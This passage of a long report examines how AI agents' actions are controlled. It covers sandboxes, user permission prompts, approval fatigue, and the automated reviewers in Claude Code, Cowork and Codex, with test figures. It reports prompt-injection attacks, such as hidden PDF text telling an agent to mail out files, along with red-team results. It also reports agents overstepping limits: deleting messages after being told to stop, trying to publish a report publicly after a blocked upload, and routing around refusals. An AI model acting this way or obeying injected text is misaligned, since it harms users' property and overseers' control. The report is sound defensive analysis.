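Fixed limits block work that people want done. The no-delete mode that protects the invoices in the original job also makes the clear-out impossible. Network limits can block even more. When Cowork launched, Willison suggested in adocomplete's thread *Cowork*, on the programmers' forum Hacker News, cutting off an agent's ability to send data out. An agent following a hidden instruction might then read private files but could not send them to an attacker. Another participant replied that this would block a lot of useful work, and that even a download sends data, because an agent can put a bank login in the web address it requests. Willison agreed that cutting off the network "has huge implications on usability and capabilities".

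The argument from autonomy goes further. Adults are free to delete their own photographs or run a script they found on a forum, and general-purpose computers allow both. On this view, an agent is just another program, and its maker has no right to stop the owner from running a risky command.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, comes close to this position in its default settings. Its *Security trust model* says that an agent with a single trusted owner can run commands on the owner's computer without approval prompts, and calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". It also warns that the agent can run any command and, with access to the right channels, message anyone. It advises owners to assume that somebody can manipulate the model and to use a sandbox if they need a strong boundary, but leaves that decision to them.

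That offer makes sense for someone who understands it. It is less convincing for the office worker, who can't weigh a risk they don't understand and would mostly be risking other people's property. The invoices belong to the firm and may contain suppliers' bank details. Michael and Roesner give a similar warning about customer service agents, which deal with many people whose goals conflict. If one customer's wishes determined what such an agent could do, that customer could use it against the others. Autonomy is therefore a much stronger argument for letting a hobbyist experiment on a spare laptop than for letting an employee expose the company's files.

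### Where the user's decision comes in

Approving each action gives users the most control but takes the most attention. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode in mid-2026, it required explicit approval for every action that a permission rule covered, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. The office worker would therefore get a prompt before the agent sends any email, even one they have just asked it to send.

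A plan is easier for a non-expert to judge than a shell command. The agent might propose to remove temporary files, sort the invoices by supplier and draft a summary, and a user could object to any of these steps without knowing shell commands. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* tells users to review Claude's approach and then let it run. But an agent revises its plan as it learns more, and a sensible description can hide a faulty command. Checkpoints during the task may help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may already have ruined all the later steps.

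Under live supervision, the agent works without waiting for approval, and the user interrupts if something looks wrong. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They had shifted their attention from individual steps to the direction of the work. The company cautions that this works only for people technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off course, and that noticing becomes harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

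The stop button also has to work. An agent used by Summer Yue, a safety researcher, kept deleting her messages after she told it to stop. In a post that Willison reproduced, she explained that the agent had followed her earlier instruction to wait when she tested it on a small inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to make room and lost the instruction.

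Standing rules let users decide what an agent may do before a task begins. Cowork users can set a tool from a connected service to "Always allow", "Needs approval", "Always ask" or "Blocked". A user might let the agent read the calendar freely, require a prompt before it sends email, and block it from deleting messages. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists a comparable range of settings for commands: deny, allowlist, ask, auto and full. Standing rules are the form of user control closest to containment, because they can apply while nobody is watching.

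The weakness of rules set in advance is that users must anticipate what they will want. Salerno and colleagues note that when Yan let participants set such rules, participants chose "ask" for most of them, so they still had to make those decisions during the task. Rules also apply to tools, while people usually care about outcomes. Anthropic warns that "Always ask" covers only the tool the user picked, and that Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking.

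### The designs that researchers and companies have tried

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems, proposed between 2024 and 2026, in which individual users can affect an agent's permissions. Some accept rules in ordinary language. Others offer a fixed menu, like the permissions on a phone, or a structured format for writing detailed rules. One, AgentSpec, lets users write rules as programs. Five predict suitable permissions from the request and its context, without using rules from the user.

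Ordinary language suits the office worker best, but a rule like "don't send anything confidential" still has to be turned into a check that a computer can perform. If a model translates the rule, it may get the meaning wrong. A structured format avoids that problem by leaving the translation to the user, who may not be able to do it.

Michael and Roesner found that researchers mostly pursued three aims. Of the 21 systems, twelve kept the user's effort low, eleven expressed their rules in a precise formal language, and twelve enforced the rules deterministically, rather than leaving decisions to a model that may answer differently each time. No system fully achieved all three, although Michael and Roesner think one could, since several already combine two.

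Only six of the systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others adjusted their rules based on what users allowed or denied. Users could not prevent or reverse these changes, so a hurried click could affect later permissions.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and OpenAI's Codex. These were mostly better at letting users change permissions over time, but often offered few options between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer. Codex kept its reviewer off by default, which made the choice clear, but one switch applied to every tool in the session.

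The Claude chatbot's permission settings were less clear. With a tool set to "Needs approval", Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted a prompt every time could not be sure of getting one. In Cowork, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw an agent's access to a folder within a session after granting it.

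Anthropic has since addressed part of this criticism. Its help page now explains that tools marked "Needs approval" may run without a prompt in automatic mode, and the company is gradually introducing an "Always ask" option for people who want a prompt every time. The old label is still a poor one, because most people who choose "Needs approval" will reasonably expect to be asked before the tool runs.

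### What practitioners want to decide

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners which decisions they wanted to keep. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether a wider group recognised the same patterns. After a screening question, 107 of the 115 answered the permissions questions.

The respondents were willing to give up some control. Ninety-eight percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. More than four-fifths were more willing to grant a request when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and about as many when its access had a clear limit. Even people who could read the commands wanted containment, and they were more willing to delegate once they had it.

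They were more cautious about consequences. Sixty-nine percent were less likely to let an agent delete files, and 67 percent were less likely to approve an action that did not fit the task. Sixty-two percent would never grant access to sensitive data, 59 percent to email or other personal information, and 56 percent to administrator powers over the machine, but only 23 percent would never allow deletion. Whether deletion is acceptable depends heavily on the file and on whether anyone can restore it, so people want to decide case by case.

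More than half of respondents also wanted finer controls over what an agent could access. One wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time, which is a reason to give users control rather than rely on their vigilance.

The interviews give good reasons to be wary of inferring these preferences from what people approve. One practitioner had been careful at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another approved requests without much thought because of deadlines. About a third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure, so a system shouldn't treat it as evidence of what the user wants in future. Even a deliberate approval may not apply to a different case.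 A worker who has allowed 40 deletions of temporary files may still want to be asked before the agent deletes an invoice.

Refusals are ambiguous too. One interviewee, debugging a program with Codex, refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way, for instance when it can finish the job without a sensitive file. A plain "Deny" button could mean either "you may not read my password file" or "do not try anything that needs my password", and Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between the two.

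The study relies on self-reports from volunteers in technical jobs, many of whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media. Seventy-three percent of survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all. The results are useful evidence of what experienced people want to control, but they can't show whether office workers would set the same limits, or how well anyone keeps to those limits in practice.

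### What makers tell users to watch for

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) described the product as planning and carrying out tasks without waiting for step-by-step prompts, while keeping the user informed. Anthropic nevertheless told users on the product's help page to "Monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection." Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reported that Anthropic had placed much of the responsibility for safe use on its customers.

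In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) praised the product and the honesty of the warning, but objected that it was unfair to give this job to "regular non-programmer users". The objection seems right, because to follow the advice the worker would need to know what the agent normally does and how an attack would look different. A participant in the Hacker News discussion compared the advice to telling people not to click on suspicious links, and expected it to be "just as effective".

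Anthropic's Rieseberg replied to Willison that Cowork ran code in a virtual machine, and added that the documentation reflected how early the product was and that much work remained. The virtual machine did not protect the folder the user had selected, and Willison pointed out that malicious instructions might still steal a file the user had shared. Anthropic was still partly relying on the user to notice such an attack.

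The January sentence was still on the help page in late November, but Anthropic had added more practical advice around it. The company advises users to switch to manual approval when a task involves sensitive files, a new tool or an action that is hard to undo, and to stop a task if it goes beyond what they requested. Asking users to notice this is fairer than asking them to spot prompt injection, because they know what they requested. They will still miss an attack that uses the expected files and tool, such as one that adds a few extra invoices to the summary email.

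The instructions also conflict with the way people use the product. Anthropic invites Cowork users to describe an outcome, "step away" and return to finished work, but it also advises them to stay close to tasks with real consequences. For scheduled tasks, it accepts that users can't watch and tells them to avoid sensitive data and check the results afterwards. It also tells users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf, though courts may disagree about what a warning can achieve.

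OpenClaw's developers rely mainly on owners to set up the agent safely. They tell owners to decide first who may message it, then where it may act, and to trust the model least of all. They close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. An owner who configures the agent well has less to watch for, but configuration takes more technical knowledge than most office workers have. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenClaw's documentation tries to keep people alert, but judged that most average users were unlikely to fully understand the security problems.

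When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, they could not set permissions for that browser or approve or deny the agent's actions there. The agent could open Gmail without permission, although ChatGPT's chat mode needed it. This spares users the prompts, but it also denies them a decision that many practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey would have refused to give up.

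### What users want and whether an action is safe

Many permission prompts combine a question about the user's wishes with a question about technical safety. In the deletion prompt that began this report, a single "Allow" button covers both whether the worker wants to delete last year's invoices and whether the command will delete only those invoices. The worker may have no idea about the second. A worker who wants the folder tidied will press the button, and the software will treat that as approval of the command too.

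The case for leaving decisions to users is strong when the decision depends on what they want. No outside expert knows whether a colleague should receive a summary or whether a slightly blurred photograph is worth keeping. Users can still get these decisions wrong, but they have information that neither the agent's maker nor the model can reliably infer.

The case is weak for technical safety. An office worker doesn't know whether a command follows a hidden link out of the folder or whether a web address belongs to an attacker. Asking them doesn't change that, and it can mislead everyone else into thinking somebody has checked.

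A product can easily mix the user's own decisions with security checks, as one of Cowork's settings does. A worker who wants the final say over outgoing email can set the email tool to "Always ask". Anthropic explains that the user's answer then replaces the automated safety check for that tool, so the worker, who wanted to decide who gets which message, also has to spot hidden attacks. It would be better to run the check first and show the worker only the messages that pass.

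Prompts could also describe an action's consequences in terms the user understands. Salerno and colleagues suggest showing whether the action can be undone, and how. The user might see "Delete 212 invoices from last year? You can restore them for 30 days" instead of a line of shell code. Ordinary software, not the model, would have to count the files and confirm the backup, because a model under an attacker's influence could write an equally reassuring message for a different action.

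Users can judge only part of some decisions. When the worker considers installing an extension that reads scanned invoices, they know whether they want the feature, but not whether its code is malicious. They can reasonably request the extension, but someone else should vouch for it before the agent can use it.

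## The case for an automated reviewer in place of the user

A sandbox can't distinguish a planned deletion of old invoices from an accidental one, and an office worker can't read the command that would carry out either. A second AI model can help with both problems because it can read shell code and compare it with the worker's request. For example, a command that deletes last year's PDFs fits a request to delete them, but not a request only to tidy the folder.

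The argument for letting such a model replace the user starts with how rarely users refuse. Anthropic found that people approve 97 percent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, though this doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Stronger evidence for the argument is that 62 percent of users had either turned the checks off at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In those sessions a reviewer can't weaken the user's control over individual commands, because the user has already given it up.

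A reviewer may also get in the way less than a strict sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, argues that somebody has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that any task needing the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted the reviewer, the people using it completed about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). The people who chose it may already have been heavier users, so the reviewer probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

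### How auto mode judges an action

Auto mode is Anthropic's name for the setting in which a reviewer replaces most permission prompts. According to Anthropic's current manual, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order:

1. The program applies the user's own rules. A rule that forbids an action blocks it in every mode. A narrow rule that allows one, such as running a particular test, lets it through. Auto mode suspends any rule so broad that almost any command could skip the reviewer.
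2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, mostly go ahead without review.
3. The reviewer judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job.

The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has taken or is about to take. Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, because hostile text gets in through them. In the invoice job, the reviewer would see that the worker asked for a summary to go to a colleague and that the agent was about to send the whole folder to a stranger. It wouldn't see the white text in the supplier's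 PDF. A separate model scans incoming content and adds a warning to anything suspicious before the agent reads it.

Anthropic tried other arrangements. When the reviewer could also read the agent's commentary and the contents, it got worse at spotting overreach. It missed the least overreach when it saw only the actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, though, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

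Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to lean towards blocking and answers only yes or no. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case in a second stage before deciding.

In March the reviewer had more than 20 default rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. The current list is longer and includes a rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, which would cover the invoices. Many of the rules don't apply if the user has authorised the action, so the reviewer also has to decide what the user authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent prepares to delete branches from the shared server. The reviewer blocks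 this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

To lift such a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. For some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, no approval is enough, and Anthropic requires the user to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Users can also set limits in conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish anything until they have looked at it. The reviewer blocks actions that break such a limit, but it finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time. If the software condenses a long conversation and drops that message, the limit is lost, much as Summer Yue's instruction was when her agent reached her real inbox. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

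When auto mode blocks an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer route and not to work around the refusal. The user sees a notification and can let the agent retry the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary permission prompts return. If the reviewer gives no verdict, the action doesn't run. In one case inside Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

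### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, its subscription for smaller organisations (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By 10 July, all Claude Code users could choose it. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*), while Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in. By November, it was the default on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, except for organisations using Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

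The change then reached people who don't program. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions on individual and Team plans in most Claude apps, including Cowork on the desktop, the web and phones. Cowork's side panel in the Chrome browser already started in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Elsewhere, Enterprise customers still start with manual approval, and their administrators can remove auto mode altogether.

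Some of these users never set out to use an agent. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company began merging Cowork with ordinary chat on individual plans in September, so any conversation there can turn into a task in which Claude takes actions.

### What lies beneath the reviewer in the office apps

New Cowork tasks on individual plans run in the sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Since 6 October 2026, users have not been able to run them on their own computers instead, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. The local virtual machine remains for older tasks and for Team and Enterprise customers who run Cowork on their own computers. In both cases, office workers still have isolation in addition to the reviewer.

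That isolation applies to code, and Anthropic says it "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does." An agent with access to the invoice folder and a mail account can read a supplier's PDF and send an email without running any code. Unless the worker has blocked the tool that sends email, the main protections against the hidden instruction are the model's training, the scan of incoming content and the reviewer.

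The reviewer checks only some actions in these apps. Anthropic lists those involving connectors, plugins and the browser, and some others, such as fetching websites. A connector tool that the user has set to "Always allow" skips the check unless the connector marks it as destructive. Permanent deletion still needs the user's permission, so the office worker sees the prompt about ".tmp" files even in auto mode.

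Cowork also goes back to asking the user when the reviewer repeatedly blocks Claude's actions. That makes sense for a programmer, who can work out why the actions were blocked. But an office worker starts getting prompts again just when the agent has repeatedly tried things that a model trained to read commands classified as dangerous. Ending the task or passing the requests to an administrator would be safer.

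### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review*, a page in OpenAI's developer manual, explains that the agent stays in the same sandbox, with the same limits on files and the network. The only change is that a second agent, instead of the user, answers its requests to go outside the sandbox.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of an automated reviewer with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where they needed no approval. With manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

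This reviewer approves about 99 percent of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's users do, so a high approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer is bad. Which requests it refuses matters more. Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so OpenAI tested the reviewer's refusals mostly on artificial ones. It refused 90.3 percent of the overreaching actions and 99.3 percent of the prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. When other kinds of injection were included, such as destructive deletion, it refused 90.2 percent of all injections, although Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses minor. They warn that Auto-review is not "a guarantee of security" and can't be relied on to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

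Codex and Claude Code combine the reviewer with containment differently. In Codex, the reviewer handles only exceptions to a sandbox, so actions it doesn't review remain confined. In Claude Code, the sandbox for shell commands is a separate feature, and auto mode works with or without it. A developer who uses auto mode without the sandbox depends on the reviewer for every risky command. Codex has the sounder design, but its reviewer was off by default when Michael and Roesner tried it in the middle of the year.

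### How well the reviewers perform

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It also missed nine of 52 real overreaching actions, or 17 percent, a rate Anthropic called "the honest number". With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer could be better or worse at catching.

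Anthropic could have caught more overreaching actions by using the first stage alone, which missed 6.6 percent of them. But that stage also blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Over 200 ordinary actions, that would mean 17 mistaken blocks, compared with about one for the full process. Programmers would probably turn off a reviewer that interfered so often. A product for people who can't repair the damage might reasonably accept more false alarms.

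Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Serious harm here means at least the equivalent of deleting rows from a company's live database.

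The difference is encouraging, but users weren't assigned to the two modes at random. Auto mode was optional in those months, and the people who chose it may have worked differently. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged a larger share of sessions in one mode than in the other, the difference across all sessions could be quite different.

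Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer more aggressively. In a two-week pilot, it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent.

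Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks, so the ones Apollo held back are a fairer test. On these, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Starting from a 12 percent miss rate, that works out to just under 8 percent, so most of the improvement carried over to new attacks. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be very different.

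Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test prompt injection, wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 42 attempts succeeded, or 5.83 percent.

The result is weak evidence that Anthropic's reviewer works. With no reviewer and all permission checks off, only 0.09 percent of the attacks on the Claude models succeeded, about one in 1,100, so the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. The Codex figures are better evidence that reviewers work, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and less than a third as often with Auto-review.

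Some attacks could still succeed even though none of the 720 attempts did. If all the attempts had been independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4 percent. But ten runs of one scenario have a lot in common, and if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the upper limit is about 4 percent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the current one. The comparison with OpenAI is limited too, because both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in either company's own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

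None of these tests involved office workers. Anthropic says its data are specific to Claude Code, though it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. When Claude operates a browser or the user's computer, the reviewer can see the latest screenshot, whereas in Claude Code it doesn't see what the agent has read. The miss rates for programmers are therefore only a rough guide to how well the reviewer protects someone sorting invoices.

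### Where the reviewer ranks

Willison responded the day after Anthropic announced the August default, and accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in a separate experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode had let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection, the danger that worried him most. His request is fair, since Anthropic paid for the Trajectory Labs tests and published them itself. He still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

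In the hierarchy of controls, an automated reviewer is an engineering control, but it ranks near the bottom of that group. It works without the user's attention and doesn't tire, and if it is on by default, nobody has to choose to use it. But like a sensor that stops a machine when it detects a hand, and unlike a fixed guard, it has to recognise the danger every time. If it misses 17 percent of overreaching actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84 percent. If all ten actions target a payroll folder, a sandbox without access to that folder blocks every one, provided the sandbox has no holes.

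The reviewer is still a better safeguard against technical dangers than a permission prompt, at least for someone who can't read the command. It is much weaker at judging what the user wants. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, it treated a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The reviewer has only the user's messages to judge by, and an office worker's request to "tidy this folder" contains very little information about what the user would allow.

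Anthropic's own ranking is similar. In its May post on containment, it described auto mode as one layer of defence "inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one." In the same post, however, Anthropic says the model has to "pick up the slack" where limits on the environment aren't available, and that auto mode exists for this purpose. Both statements can be true, but the second describes a fallback, and Anthropic has since made auto mode the default without requiring the Claude Code sandbox to be on. The new default is still an improvement for people who approved everything or had turned the checks off, but Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who read each command carefully.

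Most office workers can't do that kind of careful review. Anthropic's advice that users consider manual approval for their riskiest Cowork tasks is therefore doubtful, because switching to manual approval also removes the automated check on each action.

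## How often users catch harmful actions

Manual approval makes a risky task safer only if users refuse the actions they should refuse. The case for containment depends on users missing most of these actions. The case for user judgment depends on users catching at least the ones that go against their wishes, while the case for an automated reviewer depends only on the model catching more than the person it replaces. Users refused 14 percent of the harmful requests in one 2026 experiment and 76 percent in part of another.

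### Inattention before AI agents

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less skill and awareness its operators keep for when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents repeat this pattern. They also point to automation bias, which is accepting a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to complacency, which is no longer watching a system closely because it usually works. An agent encourages both because most of the actions it asks to take are harmless, so users who approve them without reading rarely regret it.

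Security researchers found much the same with warnings. Android phones used to list an app's permissions before installing it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each group, only 17 percent paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and only 3 percent of the survey respondents could answer all three questions about what permissions meant. So a warning may protect very few users even if everyone reads it.

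In another well-known experiment, Stuart Schechter and colleagues removed the picture that a bank's website used to show it was genuine. Of 25 people using their own accounts, 23 typed in their passwords anyway. *Commentary on new usable security research* argues that the experiment misjudged how people behave in studies, and so overestimated how often they ignore such signs in real life. Participants who were playing a role behaved less securely than those who used their own passwords, which gives the objection some support. The same doubt applies to the largest experiment on AI agents.

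### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared it with people answering permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

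Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the dangerous command. The reviewer blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. With so many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is only about two percentage points. A chart that Willison reproduced from the announcement describes the testers as developers, so most of them could presumably read a shell command. Office workers would be unlikely to do better on the same prompts.

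The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and that 110 got past both. If the testers had checked only the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, they would have caught six. People would therefore have added almost nothing as a second check, at least against commands of this kind.

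The testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline is probably due to approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same person over time. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve commands from the start.

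The early figure matters more for designers. If 83 percent of testers approved a dangerous command before they had much chance to tire, fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. Showing users fewer prompts would help, but it would not by itself make them reliable at catching dangerous commands.

The 13.6 percent figure is a poor estimate of how people protect their own files, because the testers had nothing of their own at stake. Approving a destructive command can even be reasonable in a disposable test environment. Three of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment, and 31 percent of the survey respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Knowing about the evaluation might have made the testers more careful, or reassured them that the organisers would not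 let anything go wrong.

The true rate is probably higher for people with something to lose. But it would have to be more than six times as high to match the reviewer's, and the bank experiment gives little reason to expect that, since 23 of 25 people failed even though the password protected their own money.

A fair comparison would also need the rate of false alarms, because a tester who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones but finished no work. Anthropic reports how often the testers refused the dangerous command but not how often they refused harmless ones. The choice of commands also favours the reviewer, because the commands were obviously dangerous. In Anthropic's March test, the reviewer missed 17 percent of real overreach, where the danger depends on what the user agreed to.

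Reports of real losses come from users who had plenty at stake, but they can't supply a catch rate because they leave out the harmful commands that users refused. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information, with some reports counted in both groups. These reports do suggest that many users are no longer reading prompts at all by the time an accident happens.

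### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. By August they approved 97 percent, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

That inference is weak when most prompts concern harmless commands, as a little arithmetic shows. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *f* the share of harmless requests that a user refuses, and *m* the share of harmful ones that the user approves. The approval rate is then

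(1 − *h*)(1 − *f*) + *hm*

When harmful requests are rare, a user's approval rate is almost the same whether they catch all of them or none. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a user refuses 3 percent of the harmless ones for ordinary reasons, such as preferring a different tool. That user would approve 96.9 percent of all requests if they caught every harmful one and 97.0 percent if they caught none.

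The rise from 93 to 97 percent does not prove that people became more careless. Anthropic released new models between March and August that may have proposed fewer unwanted actions, and the people still answering prompts in August may have differed from those answering in March. The rate also leaves out every command that users had exempted from prompts. By June, half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to cover almost anything.

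Users' reports of their own vigilance are mixed. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully and 34 percent said they skimmed them. But 77 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. Approving routine requests quickly and examining alarming ones is a sensible way to use limited attention, and it would produce a very high approval rate. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the whole C drive, a request that is easy to notice even at a glance.

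Relying on user vigilance fails when a dangerous request looks routine or when people are less alert than they believe. The formative study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often don't notice when their oversight lapses.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets. Nearly two-thirds often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67 percent among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone can review the code carefully and still pay little attention to what the agent does while producing it. This matters because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

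Developers who knew about the dangers of agents tended to be less careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. Heavy reliance on agents may still explain some of it, since people who delegate more have more chances to hear about accidents and to click through prompts.

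### Plans and permission prompts

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Both figures come from the same product and presumably many of the same people, so an unwillingness to say no can't by itself explain the low rejection rate for permission requests.

Users can check a plan against what they wanted, but a permission prompt usually comes later, when they have accepted the aim and are judging only a technical step. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34 percent had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

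Some of the gap may exist because plans are wrong more often than commands. Users can also reject a plan to ask for a better one, whereas refusing a command may delay work they want done. The 39 percent therefore measures how often people push back, and nobody knows how many of the plans they accept are harmful.

Approving the plan also leaves the execution unchecked. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that their oversight involved much more than answering prompts. They set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. But Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. A user who has read the plan closely may then be less careful about checking commands that depart from it.

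### Yan's experiment with people outside software

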